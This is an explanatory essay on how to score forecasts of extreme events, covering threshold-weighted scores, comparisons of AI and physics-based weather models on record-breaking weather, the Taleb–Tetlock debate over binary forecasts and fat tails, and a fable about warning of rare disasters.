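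| Mean of forecast | Actual temperature | CRPS | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 °C | 43 °C | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 41 °C | 38 °C | 2.44 | 0.60 |
| 41 °C | 30 °C | 10.44 | 0.60 |
| 36 °C | 43 °C | 6.44 | 3.00 |
| 36 °C | 38 °C | 1.45 | 0.00 |
| 36 °C | 30 °C | 5.44 | 0.00 |

Under the weighted score, it doesn't matter whether the temperature reaches 38 °C or 30 °C, because both are below the record. But the warmer forecast gets a penalty of 0.60 on those days for putting so much probability above 40 °C. Someone who scored only record-breaking days would never see this false alarm.

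In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the threshold-weighted CRPS restored the correct ranking of the three forecasters. When it counted only thresholds above 1.64, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018, the unconditional forecaster 0.019 and the extremist 0.575. But it hardly distinguished the perfect forecaster from the unconditional one, who knew nothing about individual cases.

They also tested four statistical models on American economic growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. Two of the models used only the past values of the variable they were forecasting, and two also used other economic data. In each pair, one model had fixed parameters and the other let its parameters and volatility change over time. These are the scores for forecasts of the current quarter:

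| Model | Growth, all quarters | Growth, weak quarters only | Growth, threshold-weighted | Inflation, all quarters | Inflation, high quarters only | Inflation, threshold-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One variable, fixed | 0.330 | 0.654 | 0.062 | 0.167 | 0.214 | 0.026 |
| One variable, changing | 0.292 | 0.659 | 0.052 | 0.143 | 0.236 | 0.018 |
| Several variables, fixed | 0.385 | 0.827 | 0.062 | 0.170 | 0.203 | 0.027 |
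| Several variables, changing | 0.359 | 0.798 | 0.059 | 0.162 | 0.302 | 0.022 |

Quarters counted as weak if growth was below 0.1%, and as high-inflation if inflation was above 0.98%. Each group made up about a tenth of the sample, or roughly 11 quarters.

The one-variable model with changing parameters was best over all quarters. When only the extreme quarters were scored, it fell narrowly behind for growth and dropped to third for inflation. It ranked first again under threshold weighting. Scoring only the high-inflation quarters also made all four models look better at forecasting inflation four quarters ahead than in the current quarter, which is hard to believe. With so few extreme quarters, some of these differences may be due to chance.

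### Choosing the weights

With a sharp cut-off at 40 °C, forecasters get no credit for distinguishing 35 °C from 39.9 °C, although 39.9 °C may be almost as dangerous as a record. Lerch and colleagues also used weights that rise smoothly with the threshold, which avoids this problem.

Another option is to weight by damage. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the threshold-weighted CRPS is the same as an ordinary CRPS computed after converting the forecast and the outcome to a different scale. The weight w(z) is the rate at which the new scale rises at z. If w(z) is the extra damage done by one more millimetre of rain, the score measures how well the forecaster predicted the damage. With equal weights above a cut-off, going from 200 to 210 mm counts the same as going from 100 to 110 mm, even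 if the rise from 200 mm floods far more houses.

Threshold weighting determines which events matter, but at each threshold it still uses the Brier score, which treats misses and false alarms symmetrically. To make misses count more, a verifier would also have to give more weight to users with low cost-loss ratios.

### Scoring a single number

Many forecasts are a single number, such as the expected rainfall. Someone who wants the lowest expected squared error should state the mean of the amounts they consider possible. Taggart splits the squared error into one part for amounts below a threshold a and another for amounts above it. Neither part gives a forecaster a reason to state anything other than the mean. For a forecast x and an outcome y, the upper part is:

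| Case | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Forecast and outcome both below a | 0 |
| Forecast below a, outcome above it | (y − a)² |
| Forecast above a, outcome below it | (x − a)² + 2(x − a)(a − y) |
| Forecast and outcome both above a | (x − y)² |

For example, suppose there is a 10% chance of 100 mm of rain and a 90% chance of none, so the mean is 10 mm. With a threshold of 20 mm, a forecast of 10 mm has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 80² = 640. A forecast of 100 mm has an expected penalty of 0.9 × 9,600 = 8,640, all of it from false alarms. If only days with heavy rain counted, the forecast of 100 mm would always get a penalty of 0, and the honest forecast of 10 mm would get 8,100.

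Taggart also interprets the penalty economically, as the average regret of users who each act when the forecast exceeds their own threshold, counting only users whose thresholds are above a.

This kind of score can reveal differences that an ordinary average hides. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) describes an earlier comparison between meteorologists' temperature forecasts and automated ones. The two did not differ significantly in ordinary squared error, but the threshold-weighted version showed that the meteorologists were better at forecasting extremes.

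### When the tail holds too few cases

A proper score rewards honest forecasts on average, but a worse forecaster can still score better in a small sample. Suppose the chance of a flood is 1% a year. One forecaster says 1% every year and another says 0%. There is an 82% chance of no flood in 20 years, in which case the second forecaster gets the better Brier score.

Threshold weighting makes this problem worse as the threshold rises. If no outcome exceeds the threshold, the forecaster who gave the lowest probabilities above it gets the best score. Lerch and colleagues demonstrated this with samples of 100 outcomes from a fat-tailed distribution. One forecast was a normal distribution, which has thin tails, and the other was halfway between the normal distribution and the true one. As they raised the threshold, statistical tests favoured the better forecast less often and the normal one more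 often.

Ordinary scores often did at least as well as weighted ones at identifying the better forecaster, even when the aim was to judge extremes. This makes sense because everyday outcomes also carry information about which forecast is right, and a high threshold discards it. But that information helps only if forecasters who do better on ordinary days also tend to do better on extreme ones, and a model could forecast showers very well yet fail on floods.

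More data would not entirely solve the problem either. Suppose floods do $1 million of damage on average. For 99% of them, the damage follows an exponential distribution, in which very large values are extremely unlikely. For the other 1%, it follows a fat-tailed distribution, in which the chance of more than z million dollars of damage is 1/(1 + z)². A forecaster who overlooks the fat tail would put the chance of a flood doing more than $20 million of damage at about 1 in 490 million, when it is about 1 in 44,000.

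This forecaster's expected CRPS is only about 0.0005% worse than that of someone who knows the true distribution. Counting only thresholds above $20 million raises the difference to about 0.0008%. Both differences are small because the expected CRPS penalty for a wrong forecast depends on the square of the error in each probability, and the square of a tiny probability is negligible.

The logarithmic score would penalise this forecaster more heavily, but it has the same weakness in principle. Brehmer and Strokorb proved in 2019 that, under mild conditions, every proper scoring rule gives some forecasts with the wrong kind of tail an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster has the right probabilities for events far larger than any in the record.

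### Extreme rain in the United States

Recent comparisons of AI and physics-based weather models show how much these choices can matter. Physics-based models solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere, while AI models learn patterns from past weather.

Loveday and Hertneky compared GraphCast, an AI model, with HRRR, an American physics-based model that represents the weather in much finer detail. They scored forecasts of six-hour rainfall at weather stations over 32 months from January 2022. They also treated the forecasts for all the points around each station as equally likely outcomes, to avoid penalising HRRR twice for slightly misplacing a storm.

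| Forecast area | CRPS, all rain | Threshold-weighted CRPS, heaviest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest grid point | HRRR better for the first 24 hours, then mixed | GraphCast better throughout |
| Areas of similar size | HRRR better throughout | HRRR better only at short lead times |

For extreme rain, HRRR's score improved much more than GraphCast's when the scoring gave credit for storms in nearby places. When Loveday and Hertneky raised the threshold to the heaviest 0.1%, HRRR was significantly better only six hours ahead, and only with the larger of the two areas they tried.

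GraphCast also predicted heavy rain much less often than it fell. An emergency planner might therefore prefer HRRR even where GraphCast has the better score, particularly if a storm warning for the next town is still useful. But meteorologists can learn to correct for a model that consistently predicts too little rain. After Loveday and Hertneky made a simple correction for this, HRRR was still better at distinguishing heavy rain six hours ahead, but from 24 hours ahead GraphCast was as good or slightly better in most comparisons.

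### Can AI models forecast record-breaking weather?

AI models learn from only a few decades of weather, so they might fail when a heatwave or storm exceeds anything in their training data. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records from 2020. A record is a value beyond any seen at the same place in the same month between 1979 and 2017. One heatwave can produce many records at neighbouring places.

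Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the European Centre's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. The AI models generally had smaller errors over all cases, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking cases at almost every lead time. The more extreme the record, the more the AI models underestimated it. The researchers concluded that these models have a structural problem with extrapolation. In a KIT press release (2026), one of them, Sebastian Engelke, called physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events.

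But the perfect forecaster in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues shows the same pattern. GraphCast was trained to minimise squared error, which favours predicting the mean of the possible outcomes. Pangu-Weather and FuXi were trained to minimise absolute error, which favours the median. Both the mean and the median are less extreme than many of the outcomes. HRES follows one possible course of the weather and doesn't smooth out its extremes like this. Selecting cases where a record occurred therefore favours HRES even if the AI models use the available information equally well.

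Zhang and colleagues knew about the forecaster's dilemma and added other tests. HRES also beat the AI models when they selected cases in which the forecast, rather than the outcome, broke a record. This test is useful for checking whether forecasts of records come true, but it leaves out records that a model failed to predict. Their strongest additional evidence is that HRES caught more records than the AI models for the same share of false warnings. However, in their main analysis they compared HRES and the AI models against different reconstructions of the weather.

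Biegert and colleagues tried to measure how much information a forecast gives about extremes, separately from how extreme its numbers are. Suppose a model forecasts 36 °C whenever there is a real chance of 40 °C. The forecast is too low, but someone who knows the model's history can still use it as a warning. They converted each model's forecasts for 2020 into probabilities, using the outcomes that had followed similar forecasts, and then scored them with the threshold-weighted CRPS. GraphCast scored better than HRES for monthly records of every type and at every lead time they tested. These results measure potential skill, because the researchers used the same year's data for the conversion and the scoring.

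They also summarise a parallel study of records in 2022, in which all the models started from the same data and faced the same test. The ranking changed with the score:

- When only observed records counted, HRES did best.
- With the converted forecasts and the threshold-weighted CRPS, HRES was best at short lead times but not consistently at longer ones.
- With Taggart's threshold-weighted squared error, HRES was worst at longer lead times.

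The AI models predicted records less often than HRES, so most of their threshold-weighted error came from misses, while most of HRES's came from false alarms. Someone choosing between these single-number forecasts still has to decide how bad each kind of error is.

### Comparing probabilities with probabilities

Newer AI models produce ensembles, which avoids comparing a mean or median with a single possible outcome. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026), Wessel, Spuler and colleagues compared two of these models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble for heat over land in 2022. Three days ahead, the AI models' Brier scores for record-breaking heat were 24% and 21% better than the physics-based ensemble's. Correcting that ensemble for its past errors improved its score by only 14%.

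The physics-based ensemble also missed more records completely. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of record temperatures were higher than all 50 of its forecasts, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles in the same year and included cold and wind. Two days ahead, all four had better threshold-weighted scores than the physics-based ensemble, by 18% to 34% for record heat and 34% to 41% for record cold. For wind, three were better by 16% to 19%, but the fourth, a small version of the GenCast model, was 29% worse. The AI models' advantage generally shrank at longer lead times.

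These results are good evidence against the claim that AI models in general can't forecast record heat. But they cover only one year, and they don't show that the older single-number models extrapolate well. According to Physics World, Zhang's team is now testing probabilistic AI models too.

The results also depend on which data represent the actual weather. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the European Centre's operational analyses, which contained 795,818 record temperatures for 2022. ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather, contained 622,799, and only 317,268 appeared in both. Against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had better Brier scores for records than the two AI models at some lead times. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models were ahead again, with WeatherNext 2 better by 10% three days ahead and by 19% three and a half days ahead. The station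 results are probably the most convincing, because none of the forecasting systems produced the station data.

Even with ensembles, scoring only the disasters can reverse the ranking. Van Velthoven and colleagues report these results for WeatherNext 2's heat forecasts two days ahead, relative to the physics-based ensemble:

| Score | All new records | Records broken by a wide margin |
|---|---|---|
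| Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases | 21% better | 61% better |
| CRPS, record-breaking cases only | 3% worse | 18% worse |

A wide margin means at least two standard deviations of the local yearly maximum for that month. Only 28 cases met this definition, and some probably belonged to the same heatwave, so the last column is weak evidence about how well either system forecasts such events.

About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement over the physics-based ensemble for all new records came from cases where no record occurred. In those cases, the ensemble had overestimated the chance of a record. For records broken by a wide margin, the ensemble's probabilities implied about eight times as many as occurred, while WeatherNext 2's implied about a third fewer than occurred.

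Avoiding false alarms improves a forecast, and a score that ignored them would reward forecasters who exaggerate the risk of extremes. But avoiding them matters less to a hospital that can cheaply call in extra staff before a heatwave than to a factory that has to shut down. The threshold-weighted CRPS averages over both kinds of user, giving every cost-loss ratio equal weight. A 21% better score therefore does not show that WeatherNext 2 is more useful to the hospital, for which a miss might do as much harm as 50 false alarms.

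## Can yes-or-no forecasts be scored without counting the damage?

Suppose Ann and Bob each forecast whether ten border disputes will turn violent. Ann is right about nine but fails to foresee a war that kills two million people. Bob foresees the war but is wrong about two skirmishes in which nobody dies. If they are equally confident in all their forecasts, Ann gets the better Brier score, because the score gives every dispute the same weight.

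The Brier score measures how good forecasters' probabilities were. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme risks, thinks such scores are nearly useless for managing catastrophes. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who runs forecasting tournaments, disagrees.

In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, Taleb and Tetlock (2013) distinguished *binary* predictions, which have a yes-or-no outcome, such as an election, from *vanilla* exposures, whose outcome can take many values, such as the number of deaths in a war. They warned that people often confuse the two, and that using binary bets to insure against vanilla losses can be disastrous. The paper's opening, reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, gives the First World War as an example. A few observers saw that the great powers might fight, but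 almost nobody expected twenty million deaths.

### How much harm lies beyond the threshold?

Taleb (2020), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, calculated how large this mistake can be. Let P(K) be the chance that damage exceeds a threshold K. Someone who knows only this chance might estimate the expected harm from such events as K × P(K), as if each of them did exactly the threshold amount of damage. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, write the true figure as

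G(K) = K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity.

The integral adds the damage above K, weighting each further dollar by the chance that the damage reaches it.

If the tail is thin, this extra term hardly matters at high thresholds. For example, if damage follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, events above any threshold K exceed it by 1 on average. The ratio of true expected harm to K × P(K) is then 1 + 1/K, which approaches 1 as K rises.

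Under a power law, the average excess grows with the threshold. Suppose that P(x) = (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest possible damage and α is the *tail index*. A smaller α means a fatter tail. If α is greater than 1, the integral equals K × P(K)/(α − 1), so

G(K)/[K × P(K)] = 1 + 1/(α − 1) = α/(α − 1).

The ratio is 1.5 for α = 3 and about 7.7 for α = 1.15 at any threshold. The table compares these ratios with those for a normal distribution, with damage measured in standard deviations above the average.

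| Chance of exceeding the threshold | Normal distribution | Power law, α = 3 | Power law, α = 1.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.37 | 1.5 | 7.7 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.15 | 1.5 | 7.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.09 | 1.5 | 7.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.06 | 1.5 | 7.7 |

An α of 1.15 is close to the value for the familiar "80/20" pattern that Vilfredo Pareto found in Italy, where a fifth of the people owned four fifths of the land.

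The ratio also changes how many false alarms one miss is worth. Suppose a town can prevent all flood damage for $1 million, and a flood counts as an event if it would do more than $10 million of damage. If every flood did exactly $10 million of damage, one miss would be worth 9 false alarms. With α = 3, the average flood above the threshold does $15 million of damage, and a miss is worth 14 false alarms. With α = 1.15, the average is about $77 million, and a miss is worth 76. Setting the cost-loss ratio therefore requires knowing the tail of the damage distribution as well as the threshold.

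If α is 1 or less, the integral is infinite. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, put the tail index of pandemic deaths below 1. A pandemic can't kill more people than are alive, so the true expectation is finite, but it may depend heavily on that limit. With α = 0.5, for instance, pandemics that kill more than 1,000 people would kill an average of 5.7 million if deaths can't exceed 8 billion, and 4.0 million if they can't exceed 4 billion.

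Past damage may not be enough to estimate the average either. Taleb and his co-authors say that when α is about 1.13, it takes 10¹⁴ observations to estimate the mean as reliably as 30 observations do for a normal distribution. They suggest treating averages as unforecastable in practice when α is 2.5 or less. Pasquale Cirillo repeats this rule in his part of *Forecasting* (2020), a large review of the field.

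They also say that when α is 2 or less, ordinary estimates of the numbers of hits and false alarms would be misleading. This seems too strong, because each occasion adds at most one hit or one false alarm, however bad the event, so these counts don't have fat tails. At a high threshold there may be too few hits and false alarms for a good estimate, but that is also true when tails are thin.

### Right forecasts and ruinous decisions

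Someone can have a good record of yes-or-no forecasts and still make terrible decisions. In Taleb's example, a trader tells his boss that the market will probably go up, and the boss is angry to discover that the trader has bet on a fall. The forecast and the bet are consistent if the market has a 70% chance of rising by 1% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%, because the expected change is −2.3%. Someone who bought every time because "up" was more likely would be right 70% of the time and go broke. A forecaster who gave a 70% chance of a rise would get the same Brier score if the possible fall were 50% instead of 10%.

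Taleb also describes two real cases. In 2007 the bank Morgan Stanley expected a fall in the property market and took a position that would profit from a small fall but lose money in a large one. It was right about the fall and lost $10 billion. The other case is XIV, an exchange-traded note that profited when markets were calm and collapsed in February 2018. Taleb simplifies its daily profit to 1 − x², where x is the size of that day's price move in standard deviations. Suppose the managers forecast that the average move in a week will be less than 1:

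| Daily moves | Average move | Forecast | Profit for the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.71 | correct | 2 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 | 0.71 | correct | −18 |

Better yes-or-no forecasts of the same questions would not have prevented these losses, because they depended on the size of the largest moves.

The probability of crossing a threshold can fall while the expected harm beyond it grows. Taleb shows this with a lognormal distribution, which is skewed towards large values. If the average damage stays at $1 million while the spread parameter σ rises from 1 to 4, the chance of above-average damage falls from 31% to 2.3%, but the expected harm from above-average events rises from $0.69 million to $0.98 million.

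A small change in the tail can also raise the expected harm far more than the probability of exceeding a threshold. Taleb's *Separating the Verbalistic from the Mathematical in Risk and Decisions* gives an example in which lowering the tail exponent α from about 1.23 to 1.01 raises that probability from 2% to 4% but makes the expected harm 37 times as large. A forecaster who noticed only that the probability had doubled would be right that the harm had increased but would miss most of the increase.

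Taleb uses the same argument to defend people who seem to exaggerate rare dangers. Psychologists have found that people overestimate the chances of floods, tornadoes and botulism, but Taleb thinks they may be allowing for how bad these events can be. With α = 1.15, someone who estimates expected harm by multiplying the threshold damage by a probability would have to treat a 1% chance as 7.7% to get the right answer. This is a reasonable defence of people who are deciding what to fear, but not of forecasters who publish probabilities, because a reader who sees 7.7% can't tell whether a flood is likely or just very destructive.

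### What forecasting tournaments are for

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo called the use of forecasting tournaments to assess tail risks a "masquerade". Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that the tournaments were never meant for that. IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence community, had sponsored them to improve analysts' answers to questions that events would soon settle. The organisers chose questions about events that experts considered 10% to 90% likely, such as the collapse of the Assad regime in 2013. They avoided questions that almost everyone would get right, such as whether a nuclear war would kill more than 100 million people the next day.

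Tetlock's team identified and trained unusually accurate forecasters, whom they called *superforecasters*, and combined forecasts statistically. On more than 400 questions over four years, the team's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of an official control group, rival research teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

Tetlock and colleagues then separate forecasters' skill from the question of how cautious policymakers should be. Better forecasting raises the whole curve of hit rates against false alarm rates, and policymakers choose which point on the curve to act on. The next table gives their illustrative figures for superforecasters and ordinary forecasters. The last two columns apply the same rates to an event with a base rate of 1%, much rarer than the events in the tournaments.

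| Hit rate | False alarm rate, superforecasters | False alarm rate, others | False alarms per hit, superforecasters | False alarms per hit, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% | 32 | 61 |
| 84% | 50% | 67% | 59 | 79 |
| 99% | 90% | 96% | 90 | 96 |

The superforecasters' advantage is large for someone who can accept missing half the events but small for someone who wants to catch 99% of them. Warning every time would produce 99 false alarms per hit, and the superforecasters would save the second person only about a tenth of them. If one miss were as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the best point on the superforecasters' curve would be worth only about 1% as much as perfect forecasts. The curves support Tetlock's claim that skill and caution are separate, but they also show why someone who worries mainly about catastrophe might not care much about this amount of skill.

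Experts did much better in a later paper that Tetlock co-wrote. According to *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), someone who acted whenever experts put the chance of nuclear proliferation within five years at 30% or more would have caught 82% of cases, with a false alarm rate of 4%. At a base rate of 1%, this would mean about five false alarms per hit. But many countries have no prospect of building a bomb, and correctly dismissing them keeps the false alarm rate low. The IARPA tournaments left out such easy questions.

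Tetlock and colleagues defend ordinary forecasts partly because they can provide early warnings. A naval skirmish in the South China Sea may matter little in itself, but it could signal that war between China and the United States is becoming more likely. They compare dismissing their work to dismissing a method that improves eyesight by 30% because it still doesn't let people see predators miles away.

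They also admit that their methods may not work for very rare events. They see sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of selecting and training forecasters to shrink towards zero as events get rarer, and say nobody knows how soon this happens. They hope that new measures, such as the extremal dependence indices, will help and that tournaments on existential risks will provide evidence. Their 2022 reply therefore supports forecasting the kinds of events the tournaments tested, but gives little reason to trust a superforecaster who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000.

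### Can precaution do without probabilities?

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo want societies to act early against some dangers instead of waiting for good forecasts. People fasten a seat belt before the accident, and passengers who doubt the pilot's skill should leave before take-off. The argument applies to *systemic* risks, in which harm multiplies, as it does with infections but not with car crashes. For these risks they demand evidence that something is harmless, rather than evidence that it is harmful. They accept that some claims of risk are frivolous, so they limit the rule to systemic risks.

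Tetlock and colleagues think that sorting serious claims from frivolous ones requires a judgement of probability, even if nobody states it. Without one, anybody who could invent a frightening enough story could block a technology, such as genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. Governments can't prepare fully for every danger, so they also have to decide which are more likely.

This objection seems right. Asking whether a harm multiplies rules out some claims, but many far-fetched stories describe a harm that spreads, and someone then has to judge whether the story could be true.

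But the probability often doesn't need to be precise. Suppose a precaution would prevent a catastrophe whose harm is a million times the precaution's cost. The cost-loss ratio is then one in a million, so anyone confident that the chance of catastrophe is higher than that should act, without working out whether it is 0.1% or 5%. Taleb and his co-authors recommend several pandemic measures that they regard as cheap, such as face masks, monitoring travellers from far away and cancelling events where many people could catch a disease at once.

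More expensive measures need better forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent American president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if the CIA's briefings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%. In the cost-loss model, this changes the decision about every measure that costs between 1% and 10% of the loss it would prevent, which could include a great deal of preparation. In their 2023 reply, Taleb and colleagues ask whether raising the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference. This affects only measures that cost between 15% and 17% of the loss. Both examples are fair, and the value of a better probability depends on how many decisions it changes.

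### The 2023 reply

The reply also offers a new result about the gap between probability and harm. Planners sometimes choose a probability first and then ask how much damage it corresponds to. An engineer might design a dam for the flood that has a 1% chance of being exceeded each year. Under a power law, that level is

K = m × P^(−1/α).

With α = 1.15, the damage level exceeded with probability P is about 55 times the minimum damage m if P is 1%, and 406 times if P is 0.1%. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance of exceeding the higher level when the true chance is 0.1%. The error adds less than 0.0001 to the expected Brier score. But a planner who relied on this forecast to choose the level with a 1% chance of being exceeded would prepare for about seven times as much damage as necessary. The opposite error would leave the planner badly unprepared.

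Taleb and colleagues treat the probability itself as uncertain and model it with a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. They show that the average of K can be infinite even though the error in the probability is small and bounded. This happens when the tail is fat enough and the beta distribution puts enough weight on probabilities close to zero. If the planner can rule out probabilities that small, the error in K is limited. For example, with α = 1.15 and a probability known to lie between 0.5% and 2%, K lies between 30 and 100 times m.

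The result is a good reason not to turn an expert's rough probability into a design standard. But it doesn't apply directly to a tournament question such as "Will more than 1,000 people die?", where the threshold K is fixed and forecasters estimate only the probability P. If the tail index is known, a 10% error in P causes only a 10% error in the expected harm.

Under Taleb and colleagues' own formula, a good forecast of P(K) sets a minimum for G(K), which contradicts their stronger claim that being good at predicting P(K) provides "no information" about G(K). Every event above the threshold does at least K of damage, so G(K) is at least K × P(K). A reliable 10% chance of a war that kills more than a million people means at least 100,000 expected deaths, although the true figure could be far higher. If the chance rises to 20% and the shape of the tail stays the same, the expected deaths double.

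Taleb and his colleagues do disagree here with Tetlock and his colleagues, who call the two approaches complementary. Taleb and Tetlock also disagree about their joint 2013 paper. Tetlock thinks it recognised that the approaches complement each other, while Taleb reads it as denying this for fat-tailed variables. Its abstract stresses the differences, which fits Taleb's reading better. But Taleb's examples show only that a probability isn't enough to calculate expected harm, not that it is unnecessary.

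Much of the rest of the dispute concerns different tasks. Tetlock's tournaments were meant to find people who can predict whether a regime will fall this year. An insurer needs to know how large its claims could become, which it can't learn from a tournament. Nor can an intelligence analyst use the tail index of past wars to predict whether there will be a war next month.

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo also raise a problem with judging forecasts that people act on. In June 2020 Anthony Fauci, then a leading American health official, warned that infections could reach 100,000 a day. They regard this as a statement of what might happen without action, which shouldn't be scored as a simple prediction. If a warning leads people to prevent an epidemic, scoring it only by the outcome counts it as a false alarm. Weather forecasters rarely face this problem, because precautions don't change the weather.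 For pandemics and wars, a fair score requires either a forecast that states what people are assumed to do or an estimate of what would have happened if they hadn't responded to the warning.

### Would more thresholds or full distributions help?

Forecasters could answer several questions instead of one, giving the chance of more than 1 million deaths, 10 million, 100 million and so on. This would show some changes that a single threshold misses. In the lognormal example, the chance of above-average damage fell as the tail grew fatter, but the chance of damage more than 100 times the average rose from about 1 in 6 million to 1 in 1,200.

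The formula for G(K) implies that if forecasters gave correct probabilities for every level from K up to some highest threshold, those probabilities would account for all of the expected harm except the damage above that threshold.

| Highest threshold | Share of expected harm missing, α = 3 | Share missing, α = 1.15 |
|---|---|---|
| K | 33% | 87% |
| 10K | 0.3% | 62% |
| 100K | 0.003% | 44% |
| 1,000K | almost none | 31% |
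| 1,000,000K | almost none | 11% |

When α = 3, using a few thresholds nearly resolves Taleb's objection, but when α = 1.15, the thresholds leave out almost a third of the expected harm even if the highest is 1,000 times the lowest. Taleb similarly argues that reproducing an unlimited market loss would take infinitely many yes-or-no bets.

Real losses have limits, which helps. If K is 1 million deaths and no event can kill more than 8 billion people, thresholds up to 1 billion would leave out only 11% of the expected harm, even with α = 1.15. Getting the probabilities right at such high thresholds is harder, because an error in the chance of a billion deaths might not show up in any score for centuries.

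A full probability distribution covers every threshold and contains everything needed to calculate the expected harm, so in principle it meets Taleb's objection, but only if its tail is accurate. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) hardly penalises a forecaster who overlooks a fat tail. Taleb and his co-authors also complain that distributions built only from past observations leave out extremes that haven't happened yet.

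Tetlock and colleagues accept that forecasting tail risks would require continuous distributions and different scores. They suggest the logarithmic score, which penalizes forecasters much more heavily than the Brier score for giving a tiny probability to something that happens. If a catastrophe strikes, someone who gave it a chance of 1 in a million gets a logarithmic penalty of 13.8, compared with 9.2 for someone who said 1 in 10,000. Their Brier penalties would both be almost exactly 1. But if the catastrophe doesn't strike, the two forecasters get almost identical penalties under either score.

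Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo prefer to use extreme-value theory to estimate the tail index from past extremes, and then extrapolate. They drew random samples of 30 from a list of 72 historical pandemics and found that their estimates of the index stayed fairly stable. This is better evidence about the shape of the tail than anyone's intuition, but it doesn't show how likely a pandemic is this year. They themselves argue that growing global travel makes the historical intervals between pandemics a poor guide to current risk. Somebody still has to judge how much the risk has changed, and forecasters could help with that.

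The two methods can therefore be combined when α is clearly above 1. Suppose forecasters give a 2% chance that a flood will do more than $10 million of damage next year. With α = 3, the expected damage from such floods is 1.5 × $10 million × 2%, or $300,000. With α = 1.15, it is about $1.5 million. Given enough years or enough similar towns, a verifier can use the Brier score to check such probability forecasts. Choosing between the two damage estimates requires separate evidence about the largest floods.

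## How can skill at predicting catastrophes be judged from a short record?

When a disaster is very rare, it can take thousands of years for an honest forecaster to outscore someone who always says that nothing will happen, even under a proper scoring rule.

In a 2022 essay, the blogger Scott Alexander told a fable about a queen whose island has a volcano with a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Honest volcanologists sometimes notice something odd about the lava and tell her they aren't sure what it means. Her other advisers secretly belong to a cult devoted to a rock that reads "the volcano is not erupting", and they confidently repeat those words to her. The queen punishes people who raise false alarms and promotes the cultists. After 500 years all her advisers are cultists, and nobody warns her before the volcano kills everyone.

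The cultists benefit from the accuracy paradox that Finley's critics pointed out, but a proper score for probabilities might expose them.

### Five hundred quiet years

Suppose that warning signs appear in 2% of years, and that every eruption happens in one of those years. The chance of an eruption in a year with signs is then 0.001/0.02, or 5%. An honest forecaster announces 5% in those years and 0% in the others, while a cultist always announces 0%. Their expected Brier penalties per year are:

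- Honest forecaster: 0.02 × (0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05²) = 0.00095
- Cultist: 0.001 × 1² = 0.001

The honest forecaster's expected score is only 5% better than the cultist's. Each warning that no eruption follows adds a penalty of 0.0025 to the honest forecaster's score and nothing to the cultist's, so the honest forecaster scores worse over any period with a warning but no eruption. The chance of 500 years without an eruption is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, and such a period would contain nine or ten warnings on average.

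When the volcano does erupt, the honest forecaster gets a penalty of 0.9025 and the cultist gets 1. That difference makes up for 39 quiet warnings, and an eruption comes after only about 19 on average. The honest forecaster therefore usually takes the lead at the first eruption, though a long quiet period can erase that lead. The honest forecaster would need about 9,000 years to have a 95% chance of being ahead.

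### Is the queen to blame?

Alexander also described a futurist who always predicts that nothing will change and gets the best Brier score. Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger, objected in *Rock is Strong* that the futurist's score would explode as soon as something changed. This is true of the logarithmic score, but the Brier penalty for one question can't exceed 1, so the futurist could recover.

Mowshowitz thinks the main problem is that the queen asked for warnings and then punished people for giving them. He suggests several things she could do instead:

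- Work out how often alarms should happen, and become suspicious if there are too few.
- Set up three departments that watch the volcano without talking to each other.
- Occasionally dump something strange-smelling near the volcano and see who reports it.

The first of these would work much faster than waiting for an eruption. If signs appear in 2% of years, an honest department has less than a 2% chance of issuing no warnings in 200 years. But the queen would have to know how often to expect signs, and cultists could avoid suspicion by raising alarms at random. Planting false signs would catch these cultists, but this method tests only whether advisers notice signs people already know about.

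Mowshowitz also argues that ignoring small risks is sometimes right. Alexander's essay describes a doctor who tells every patient that their symptoms are nothing serious and misses two or three serious illnesses in her career. Mowshowitz estimates that she sees 160,000 patients and misses three cancers, one of which nobody could have treated. Saving one life would mean investigating 80,000 people, some of whom would get harmful and unnecessary treatment. This reasoning again follows the cost-loss model. Mowshowitz accepts that the calculation would be very different for a disease that could kill everyone.

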